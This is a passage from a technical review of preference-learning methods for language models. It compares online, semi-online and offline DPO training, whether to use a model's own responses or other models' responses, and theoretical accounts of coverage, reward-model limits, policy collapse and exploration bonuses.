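The importance of timing depends on the loss. Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that trains the model to imitate the better response in each pair and does not use the worse one. Online training still beat training on the original pool, except on Chatbot Arena. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled online data matched the online run, so the content of the data was enough to explain the gap.

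Policy size also matters. Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters on three of the datasets, using the same preference model. On two of them, training on the shuffled data came closer to online training as the policy grew, while training on the original pool did so more slowly. Larger models may depend less on the order of the data, though the original pool remained a disadvantage.

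These 2024 experiments used T5, a model family from 2020. Most of the policies were small even by 2024 standards, and responses in fine-tuning were at most 128 tokens long. The prompts came from the training data, so the results do not show how well either method generalizes to new prompts.

### Repeating a pool or refreshing it

Later studies mostly use larger chat models and an external reward model that labels both the fixed pool and the fresh samples. Some experiments start with pairs of the model's own responses and test whether to keep training on them or replace them with fresh ones.

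Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compared offline and on-policy training that started from the same preference pairs. In their summarization test, Pythia-1.4B wrote two summaries of each post, and a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model picked the better one. The offline run made five passes over these pairs. The on-policy run used them once, then collected new pairs from the updated model for each of four further rounds. Across five repetitions, the on-policy runs improved quickly, as the team's theory of improving coverage predicts. The offline runs leveled off early and got worse after the first pass.

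The second test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and prompts from UltraFeedback. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates; the model's rate before training was 32.0%. Preference distillation replaces each yes-or-no label with the probability implied by the reward model's scores.

| Loss | Offline, three passes | On-policy, round 1 | On-policy, round 2 | On-policy, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
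| DPO | 41.3% | 39.8% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation | 36.5% | 37.9% | 41.4% | 44.0% |

Offline DPO gained 9.3 points and on-policy DPO gained 13.5. Offline DPO scored slightly higher on ARC, a test of science questions (65.6% against 64.5%), and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (57.2% against 55.5%). Fresh samples had the clearest advantage in the judged chat responses.

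More rounds did not always improve the win rate. Kim and colleagues also ran REBEL, which fits the policy to differences in reward and measures how far the policy moves from the previous round's version instead of the original. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth.

The on-policy runs had more information as well as fresher responses. In the summarization test, they used five times as many labelled pairs as the offline runs. A third run with the same number of pairs as the on-policy runs, all from the starting model, would show how much of the gain comes from the number of labels alone.

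### How often to refresh

If slightly old data is harmless, as in the partial shuffling test, the response generator does not need an update after every training step. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the number of steps $s$ between updates. With $s = 1$, the current model writes every response. In the offline run, the generator keeps the starting model's weights throughout. Intermediate values of $s$ give semi-online training.

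Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained separately on mathematics and chat. For mathematics, a program checked each answer against the known one, and DPO trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. For chat, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored several responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and DPO trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt. The first three columns show accuracy on mathematics tests. The last two show results on the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o.

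| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% | – | – |
| DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s = 5$ | – | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s = 1$ | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
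| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, updating the generator every 100 steps ($s = 100$) worked as well as updating it at every step. Online DPO also performed about as well as GRPO, which always uses fresh samples, so the source of the responses mattered more here than the choice between these two losses. In chat, Lanchantin and colleagues found $s = 100$ too unstable to use. One pass over the 1,000 chat prompts took 32 steps, so 100 steps covered about three passes.

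The 30-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 probably overstates the effect of fresh samples on quality. Athene tends to give longer responses higher rewards, and responses grew longer in the online and semi-online chat runs. The team tried to limit this by adjusting rewards for length when choosing a checkpoint, and AlpacaEval also adjusts its win rates for length. Online training on chat alone also lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%.

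Some runs updated the reference policy along with the generator, which lets a policy move further from its starting point. Updating only the reference policy improved PPO in experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, so fresh samples may account for only part of the gap in these runs.

### When other models' responses work better

Another type of experiment compares two fixed pools, one generated by the model about to be trained and the other by different models. The first pool is on-policy only at the start of training, but generating it takes less compute than sampling throughout.

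Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained five models for two rounds of DPO. In each round, the responses came either from UltraFeedback or from the model as it stood at the start of that round. The preference model PairRM labelled both. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates in percent, with "own" for the model's responses and "other" for UltraFeedback's.

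| Model | Before | Other | Own | Other, then other | Other, then own | Own, then other | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

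Llama-3, a finished chat model, did better with its own responses in both rounds. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, did best with UltraFeedback's responses in the first round and its own in the second. The last three models did better with UltraFeedback's responses from every starting point, though their win rates were below 10% and the differences were small.

Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model that has learned little about the judge's preferences rarely generates a good response, so it needs varied responses to train on. Later it gains more from high-quality ones.

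To separate these properties from the effect of which model generated the pool, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Starting from the SFT model, training on the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's win rate to only 13.5%, against 20.8% for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the Llama-3 responses raised it to 29.3%, against 23.8% for a second round on UltraFeedback and 33.3% for one on Zephyr's own responses. Zephyr generated neither the Llama-3 nor the UltraFeedback responses, so the change in ranking between those two pools cannot come from one of them being on-policy.

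Sun and colleagues also propose a way to predict which pool will work better. For each prompt, the preference model compares two responses from the model being trained with two from the other pool. If the trained model's responses win more than half of these comparisons, the developer should train on them. (The caption to the results gives the formula for the opposite share, but the algorithm and the results fit this one.) Before training, the share was 62% for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2. The rule made the right choice except when Zephyr had already trained on its own responses. Its responses then won 58% of comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback still gave better results in the second round.

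They repeated the experiment for the first three models with SLiC-HF, another loss for comparison data. The pattern was similar except in one case, where Llama-3 reached 28.9% after a round on UltraFeedback and then dropped to 12.7% after a second round on its own responses. The same sequence with DPO had reached 40.6%.

### Different tasks and mixed pools

An average over all prompts can hide opposite effects on different types of prompt. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models with DPO, using response pairs from UltraFeedback in one run and an equal number from the starting model in another. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled all the pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an overall win rate of 27.9% after training on UltraFeedback's responses and 27.3% after training on its own. Training on its own responses gave a win rate 5.7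 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding, but 2.9 points lower in creative writing and 3.3 points lower for personal recommendations. Response length did not explain the pattern.

Li and Khashabi suggest that a model's own responses help most when there is an objectively right answer. Open-ended prompts have many good answers, and a pool from several models is likely to contain more of them. An equal mixture of pool responses and the model's own scored 29.4% overall, higher than either source alone. For a version of Llama trained only with SFT, the mixture scored 20.6%, against 14.2% for UltraFeedback's responses and 15.2% for the model's own.

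*AIR* (2025) tested pairs that combine responses from different sources. For every prompt, the researchers collected four responses from the SFT-only Llama model and four from other models, and matched the score margins across the pools. Training on pairs with one response from each source scored 1.38 points higher than training on pairs from other models alone, and 2.56 points higher than training on pairs from the Llama model alone. This fits Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that a pool works better when at least one response in each pair comes from the starting model.

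### A small test in seven languages

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CROCO*, compared training a model on its own responses with training it on another model's responses in several European languages. EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts per language, and a reward model scored them. They then trained EuroLLM with DPO, pairing the highest-scoring response to each prompt with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average. In a second run, they trained EuroLLM on pairs from Aya 3B, a smaller model, instead. The table shows the change in EuroLLM's average score on reading, knowledge and reasoning tests after training on all languages together.

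| Pool | Danish | German | English | Spanish | French | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM's own responses | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.8 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Aya's responses | +1.7 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require the model's own responses, since Aya's gave at most 1.7 points. But the average gain was 0.4 points with EuroLLM's responses and 0.2 with Aya's, and Aya's worked better in Danish and Italian. Aya scored lower than EuroLLM on the tests in every language before training, and it generated its responses at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 0.7. The difference could therefore be due to Aya's responses being weaker or less varied as easily as to their coming from another model.

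Zhang and colleagues also tested online DPO on Danish. Offline training on EuroLLM's own responses gained about 0.6 points within 200 steps, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. To save computation, they chose the online pairs from 16 candidates instead of 64. They call the result suggestive, since it covers one language and one online method.

### Why the results differ

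The next table collects the main comparisons. A positive gap means that fresh responses, or the model's own, gave the better result.

| Study | Model | Pools compared | Labeller | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | T5, 770M | Public pool against current policy | Preference model trained on the public pool | Higher online peak on all four datasets |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | Own first round repeated against three fresh rounds | Reward model (ArmoRM) | +4.2, AlpacaEval 2 |
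| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | Llama-3.1 8B | Starting model against current policy | Answer checker | +5.0, Math500 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, chat | Llama-3.1 8B | Starting model against current policy | Reward model (Athene) | +29.9, AlpacaEval 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, online test | EuroLLM 9B | Own fixed pool against current policy | Reward model (Skywork, 8B) | About −0.6, Danish tests |
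| Sun and colleagues, first round | Llama-3 8B | UltraFeedback against own responses | Preference model (PairRM) | +6.3, AlpacaEval 2 |
| Sun and colleagues, first round | Zephyr 7B | UltraFeedback against own responses | Preference model (PairRM) | −7.1, AlpacaEval 2 |
| Li and Khashabi | Llama-3.1 8B | UltraFeedback against own responses | Reward model (Skywork, 27B) | −0.6, AlpacaEval 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, source test | EuroLLM 9B | Aya's responses against own responses | Reward model (Skywork, 8B) | +0.2, average of seven languages |

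The opposite results for Llama-3 and Zephyr come from the same team, pool and labeller, so the difference must be due to the starting model. UltraFeedback contained many responses better than Zephyr's own but few better than Llama-3's.

It is harder to explain why Llama-3 gained 6.3 points from its own responses while Llama-3.1 lost 0.6. The two models are closely related, and both experiments used UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval 2. The experiments used different labellers, which may explain the gap because the labeller determines which responses count as good. Neither team repeated its experiment with the other's labeller, so this explanation is untested.

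The two large studies of refreshing the pool, by Kim and colleagues and Lanchantin and colleagues, agree on the direction of the effect in chat but not on its size. Kim and colleagues refreshed the pool twice after the first round. Lanchantin and colleagues trained for up to 1,500 steps on 1,000 prompts, or about 47 passes, and their fully online run updated the generator after every step. This gave their online policy far more opportunity to adapt to its reward model than the policy in Kim and colleagues' study had. Neither study matched runs by their distance from the reference, as Tang and colleagues did, so some of the extra gain may come from moving further rather than in a better direction.

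## Why fresh samples help and how they can mislead

In Tang and colleagues' study, the online run did better than the offline run even though it had no additional information about the judges. Its labels came from a preference model trained on the same pool the offline run used, and by the data processing inequality, processing data cannot add information about its source. Researchers have proposed several explanations for advantages of this kind, which differ on when the advantage should disappear.

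| Explanation | Source of the gain | When the gain should disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage improves during training | New labels on responses close to the best ones | When the pool already covers those responses, or when there are no new labels |
| Judging is easier than writing | A simple reward model learned from the old labels | When judging a response is as hard as writing one |
| Reward and policy models have different limits | Whichever model can represent the truth better | When both can represent it exactly (a poor reward model should reverse the gain) |

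### Coverage that improves during training

A weak model writes few good responses, so labels on its output reveal little about which good response is best. After one update it writes more of them, and the next batch of labels is more informative. Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem for policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big),$$

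where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\phi$ is a known list of features. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the parameters after round $k$ and the best ones. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance $r$, which here compares how much the features vary among the optimal policy's responses and among the sampler's. It equals 1 at distance zero and can grow as fast as $e^{2r}$. If a round of DPO uses $n$ new pairs from the current policy, then up to constants and logarithms

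$$r_{k+1}^2 \;\lesssim\; \frac{C(r_k)}{n}.$$

Take the worst case $C(r)=e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 3 and batches of 400 pairs, with all constants set to 1:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage constant | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.5 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

The four rounds use 1,600 pairs. Drawing all of them from the starting policy would leave a distance of 0.50, and reaching 0.053 that way would take about 144,000 pairs. But the process needs large enough batches to start. With 40 pairs per round, the bound after the first round would be 3.2, no better than the starting point.

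The general result compares the number of labels needed to bring the error below $\varepsilon$. Let $R$ be the largest possible starting distance and $C = C(R)$. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the starting policy's pairs needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels. On-policy DPO needs on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C = 10{,}000$ and $R = 5$, and again ignoring constants, this gives:

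| Target error | Offline | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

Kim and colleagues summarize the on-policy requirement as $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and call the separation exponential. For very small errors, however, the other term dominates, and both methods need four times as many labels to halve the error. The remaining advantage is a factor of about $C/R^2$, or 400 in this example.

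The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimum, bounded rewards, and features that vary in every direction under the optimal policy. It also assumes a judge who labels every new pair according to the true preferences. The analysis suggests using large batches at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. Batches in between can be smaller.

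Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that minimizes the largest uncertainty about any response. Suppose three responses have a single feature with values 0, 0.5 and 1. The best design samples each extreme half the time. A policy that produces the middle response 98% of the time and each extreme 1% of the time would leave 50 times as much variance in the estimate for an extreme response. With the designed half included, the number of labels needed grows with the number of features instead of with $C$. Developers could prepare that half before training, but computing it requires known features for every prompt and every possible response, which is feasible for a short list of responses but not for free text.

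### Can coverage explain the shuffled-data result?

Tang and colleagues' shuffled pool had exactly the same coverage as the online data, yet offline training on it mostly failed to match the online run. This suggests that coverage is not the whole explanation. In Kim and colleagues' theory, the order of the pairs in a batch doesn't matter because each round finds the exact minimum of a convex loss. In the example, a learner that could find the exact minimum for all four batches at once would end up at a distance of about 0.04, slightly closer than the online learner.

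The two results are compatible if coverage limits what a model can learn from a set of labels and the order of the data affects how much of that it learns in an imperfect training run. A language model takes a limited number of gradient steps on a non-convex loss, so the result depends on whether the responses in each step are ones the model currently writes. But with a loss that only imitates the better response, the shuffled data worked as well as the online data, so coverage may be enough for some losses.

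In the theory, every round also brings new information from the judge, but Tang and colleagues' online run got none. Coverage can explain why a new label is more useful on a fresh response than on an old one, but it cannot by itself explain a gain without new labels.

### When judging is easier than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, address exactly that case. They first prove that under ideal conditions there should be no gain at all. Every policy $\pi$ defines a reward, the sum of its log-probabilities over the tokens of a response. Suppose the reward model can express the same rewards as the policy and no others. Leaving out the reference policy, the reward that best fits the comparisons is then $\log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that fits them best directly. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus maximizes

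$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y)\big] + H(\pi) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi),$$

and the maximum is at $\pi = \hat\pi$. The detour through a reward model leads back to the policy that offline training would have found. They prove a similar result with a reference policy, provided that the policy class contains the optimum.

Their experiments come close to these conditions but still show a gap. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO throughout. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy, used the same comparisons and had one extra layer. For the online run, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. According to GPT-4o, the online policies wrote better summaries than the offline ones after the same number of training steps. A round of online DPO also improved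 a policy that had already been through offline DPO. That extra round used the offline DPO policy as its new reference, and replacing the reference can help by itself. However, the online run that started from the SFT model kept that model as its reference and also beat offline DPO.

Swamy and colleagues then give evidence against several other explanations:

- **Better regularization.** Both runs used the same form of regularization, and adding a KL penalty on the model's own samples to DPO had closed only part of the gap in earlier work by Song and colleagues.
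- **Easier optimization.** If redundant samples made the best policy easier to find, more of them should help. Nearly tripling the data with additional prompts hardly changed the win rate.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** With a narrow pool, written by the SFT model alone and labelled by GPT-4o, a round of online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy. Starting from the SFT model, however, online DPO only matched offline DPO, since it was largely relabelling the same kind of response.
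- **Better judgment of unfamiliar responses.** The separate reward model was already more accurate on held-out comparisons from the original pool, so the difference begins before any unfamiliar response appears.

One proposed explanation for why fresh samples help is that a good reward function is often simpler than the policy that maximizes it. To judge a route through a maze, you only have to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs the right direction at every cell. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. On this account, the reward model learns well from a limited pool, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while offline training has to search all policies.

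For summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose the best of several responses nearly as well as one of the same size, which suggests that judging is easier than writing. The explanation also predicts that the online advantage should vanish when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they limited summaries to two words, so that writing required almost no planning, online DPO gained about one percentage point at most. When they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which counts the words that match a human-written summary in order, it gained nothing. Judging by that score is no easier than writing because it requires memorizing the human summaries, and a model that had memorized them could also write them.

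With unlimited human comparisons, the advantage should vanish for ordinary summaries too. But in the experiments, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as the share of the dataset used for training varied. Swamy and colleagues infer that the dataset is still far too small to teach the policy directly.

### Can a policy judge without learning to write?

DPO also trains a reward model, because the policy's probabilities imply a reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the policy does not have to learn to generate good responses for this reward to rank them correctly. The reward can place every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the policy's total probability of correct responses rises by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that probability was one in a million and $\delta/\beta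 = 5$, it need not rise above about 148 in a million.

One experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but generally hard to find. After a Pythia-1B policy was trained on correct and incorrect routes, its implied reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. However, the policy never generated a correct route.

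Razin and colleagues offer another reason why implied rewards are usually less accurate. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of a response, which can be similar for two phrasings of the same idea. An implied reward depends more on the exact tokens, so raising it for one response may not change it for a paraphrase, or may even lower it. Across six models trained on UltraFeedback, separate reward models were more accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, but implied rewards did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were also unfamiliar.

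This weakens one step in the argument about judging and writing, because a less accurate implicit reward doesn't prove that writing interfered with judging. Reliance on tokens might also explain the ROUGE-L result, since it doesn't lower a score that counts exact words. But under both explanations, part of the online advantage comes from the separate reward model rather than the fresh responses.

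If so, an offline method that used the separate model's judgments should close much of the gap. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* proposes such a method, which trains a preference model on the pool and then trains the policy on a mixture of the recorded verdicts and that model's estimated probabilities. The resulting policies performed about as well as those trained with iterative DPO and took about 42% less time to train. However, in Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, offline training on a reward model's probabilities did worse than ordinary offline DPO, and fresh responses improved both.

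### Different limits for the reward model and the policy

In practice, the reward model and the policy rarely have the same limits. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyze what happens with unlimited data when the reward model cannot represent the true reward, the policy cannot represent the optimal policy, or both. They measure success by true reward minus the KL penalty.

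| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the optimum** | RLHF and DPO both reach it | DPO reaches it; RLHF may not |
| **Policy class does not** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO may not, even online | Either can win |

The one-parameter example by Gopalan and colleagues belongs in the lower left cell. In that example, DPO fell slightly short of RLHF even with weights that matched its pool to the current policy's samples. Shi and colleagues construct a case in the same cell where online sampling does not help DPO.

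Fresh samples clearly help in one case in the lower right cell, where the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards but neither can represent the true one. RLHF and offline DPO then perform equally well, and online DPO can outperform both. Online DPO's pairs come from the current policy, so it fits preferences most accurately among the responses that policy gives, whereas RLHF's reward model was fitted once to the old pool. In this analysis, online DPO receives true preferences for its new pairs, so the result does not cover labels from a model trained on the old pairs.

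Shi and colleagues also explain why a policy is more likely than a reward model to be too limited. A reward model scores a finished response, while a policy must choose each token according to how the rest is likely to go. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if it ends well and 0 otherwise. After the first token A, the reference policy ends well half the time, and after B only a tenth of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy raises the odds of A against B by a factor of

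$$\frac{0.5e+0.5}{0.1e+0.9} \approx 1.59,$$

although the reward does not depend on the first token. The policy has to learn this interaction between the reward and the reference, and the reward model does not.

The same difference affects how many labels each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only $k$ of $d$ features influence the reward. With $n$ comparisons, a reward model's squared error can shrink like $k\ln d/n$, while DPO's shrinks only like $d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features are relevant, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons. Achieving the reward model's rate requires searching for the best small set of features, which quickly becomes impractical. The efficient alternative has a guarantee of order $\sqrt{k\ln d/n}$, which is weaker than $d/n$ at the large sample sizes where the lower bound for DPO applies. The proof therefore shows that the advantage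 is possible, but not that ordinary reward training achieves it.

In their experiments, a safety reward model served as the ground truth, and GPT-2 Large was the policy. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF outperformed online DPO when only the policy was weak, and online DPO did better when only the reward model was weak. Online DPO also did better when both were weak, because the reward model was the more limited of the two in this setup.

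### A model that writes its own pool

Fresh sampling replaces one selection of responses with another, made by the model in training. After several rounds, each pool reflects what the model learned from the pool before it. Chen and colleagues study this loop for IPO on a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. As in their analysis of one-time training, $P$ is the table of win rates and $\tau$ is IPO's regularization strength. Each round starts from the current policy $\pi_t$ and has three steps:

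$$\mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\mu_0, \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)} \propto \pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{1-\alpha}, \qquad \pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{(t)}\,\exp\!\big(P\mu_t/\tau\big).$$

A fraction $\lambda$ of the data is on-policy, and the rest comes from a fixed source $\mu_0$. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how closely the reference follows the current policy. The reference is frozen when $\alpha = 0$, and the developer replaces it with the current policy every round when $\alpha = 1$. The strength of each update is $1/\tau$.

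Preferences with a cycle can keep this process from settling. Suppose there are three responses, and each beats the next with probability $\tfrac12 + a$, as in rock, paper, scissors. When the model writes more "rock", "paper" wins more of its comparisons and becomes more common, which then favors "scissors". Near the uniform policy, each round rotates a small deviation and multiplies its size by

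$$\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2}}.$$

If this factor exceeds 1, the deviation grows and the policy keeps circling. With win rates of 80% and a frozen reference, this happens when $\lambda/\tau$ is above 5.8. If the reference follows the policy with $\alpha = 0.9$, the threshold falls to 2.5. If the developer replaces the reference completely each round, any amount of on-policy data is enough to keep the policy circling.

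Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees stability for every table of preferences:

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|_2 < 1.$$

The norm is the largest factor by which the table of win rates, with one half subtracted from each entry, can stretch a vector. When the condition holds, the policy converges to the same limit from any starting point. The condition is conservative. In the example, it guarantees stability only for $\lambda/\tau$ below 3.8 with a frozen reference, or below 0.38 with $\alpha = 0.9$. Halving the on-policy share allows updates twice as strong under this condition, but when $\alpha = 1$, no reduction in on-policy data is enough to meet it.

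### Collapse onto one response

Preferences with a consistent order cause a different problem. At a point where the process stands still, $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t = \pi$, and solving the update for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P\mu}{\tau(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

A reference that follows the policy with $\alpha = 0.9$ therefore has the same long-run effect as updates ten times as strong. The table shows the final probability of the best response when there are three responses with Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the original reference is uniform, and $\tau = 1$.

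| Reference | Fixed uniform pool | Entirely on-policy pool |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 40% | 40% |
| Follows the policy, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 87% | 89% |
| Replaced every round | 100% | 100% |

Almost all of the concentration here comes from moving the reference. Even with a fixed pool, the policy collapses if the developer keeps making the latest policy the new reference, because the same preferences are counted again in each round.

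Chen and colleagues prove that if preferences satisfy a strict form of strong transitivity, the policy with $\alpha = 1$ ends up giving only the best response. For smaller $\alpha$, they prove that it comes close to this when $\lambda/(\tau(1-\alpha))$ is large enough. They conclude that adding data from a diverse fixed source does not solve the problem. Under strong transitivity, the best response gains whichever opponents are chosen, though the choice affects how fast.

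They ran the loop for 3,000 rounds on each preference table built from HelpSteer. For the 118 tables with cycles, a stronger update, more on-policy data or a larger $\alpha$ produced larger swings on average, though the swings varied widely between tables at the same settings. For the 4,924 strongly transitive tables, the same changes drove the final policy's entropy towards zero. Each simulation updated four probabilities directly, without a language model, so it cannot show how quickly a real model would collapse.

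Kim and colleagues trace REBEL's late decline to the same problem, because its reference also changes every round. If every step succeeds, $K$ rounds produce a policy proportional to $\pi_0\exp(K r/\beta)$, as if the reward $r$ were $K$ times larger. In each round, their remedy subtracts from the reward part of what the policy has already learned. In their UltraFeedback experiment, the corrected version improved in all five rounds and reached 44.1%, though its final score differed from REBEL's by only 1.2 points.

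### Feedback loops in recommender systems

Recommender systems also learn from data that their own earlier choices produced. Suppose two films are equally good, but the first happens to have 60% of the clicks. If the system displays films in proportion to the square of their past clicks, the first film's share rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. The gap grows only because the system shows the first film more often, and users can't click on a film they don't see.

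Preference training works differently because every comparison also has a loser. In Chen and colleagues' model, two responses that do equally well against every opponent keep the ratio that the original reference gave them, however often each appears. The loop amplifies judges' errors as well as their preferences. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good responses 52% of the time, then with $\tau = 0.1$ and a frozen reference, the longer response ends up 1.2 times as likely as the shorter one. With $\alpha = 0.9$ the ratio is 7.4, and if the developer replaces the reference every round, it exceeds 20,000 after 50 rounds.

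Feedback can also reduce concentration, as it usually did when Gao and colleagues drew the rejected items, but not the preferred ones, from their recommender's own output. In online DPO, however, the model generates both responses, and there is no fixed set of good examples to counteract concentration.

### Exploration bonuses

A model that learns only from its own samples may never try the best response. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, therefore concludes that online preference optimization alone cannot overcome the limits of exploration when good behavior is rare. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove this for a case with only two responses. If the reference model gives the better one a tiny probability, online DPO can stay clearly below the optimum for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, with one new pair per round. That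 is about 260 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. Coverage improvement does not solve this problem, because the first batch must already be large enough to contain some good responses.

Their method, XPO, changes online DPO in two ways. Each pair has one response from the current policy and one from the reference, and the loss has an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) + c\sum_i \log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i).$$

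The responses $\tilde y_i$ are sampled from the reference, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. Minimizing the loss makes these responses less likely, so probability moves to others. In the example with the missing response $y_3$, the DPO loss was the same for a policy that never gives $y_3$ and one that gives it 90% of the time. If the reference samples are half $y_1$ and half $y_2$, their average log-probability is −0.9 under the first policy and −3.2 under the second, so the bonus favors the second.

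That choice would be reckless with a fixed pool, and the pessimistic methods for such pools do the opposite. In online training, the model soon generates $y_3$, and a judge compares it with a familiar response. If $y_3$ is poor, later updates make it less likely. Testing $y_3$ this way uses some of the available labels.

Xie and colleagues bound that price. For rewards of limited size, the number of labels needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ is at most of the order of

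$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\ln|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. The constant $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures coverage by the best possible sampling distribution instead of by the reference. In the case with two responses it is at most 2, because sampling both equally often covers any policy. The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a policy class that contains the optimum and a training run that finds the minimum of a loss that is no longer convex. Halving the error still takes four times as many labels.

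They tried the method on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.1% | 9.4 | 73.5% |
| Online DPO | 27.3% | 24.9 | 72.9% |
| XPO | 29.4% | 27.2 | 76.0% |
| Online DPO, best and worst of eight | 31.7% | 23.1 | 78.6% |

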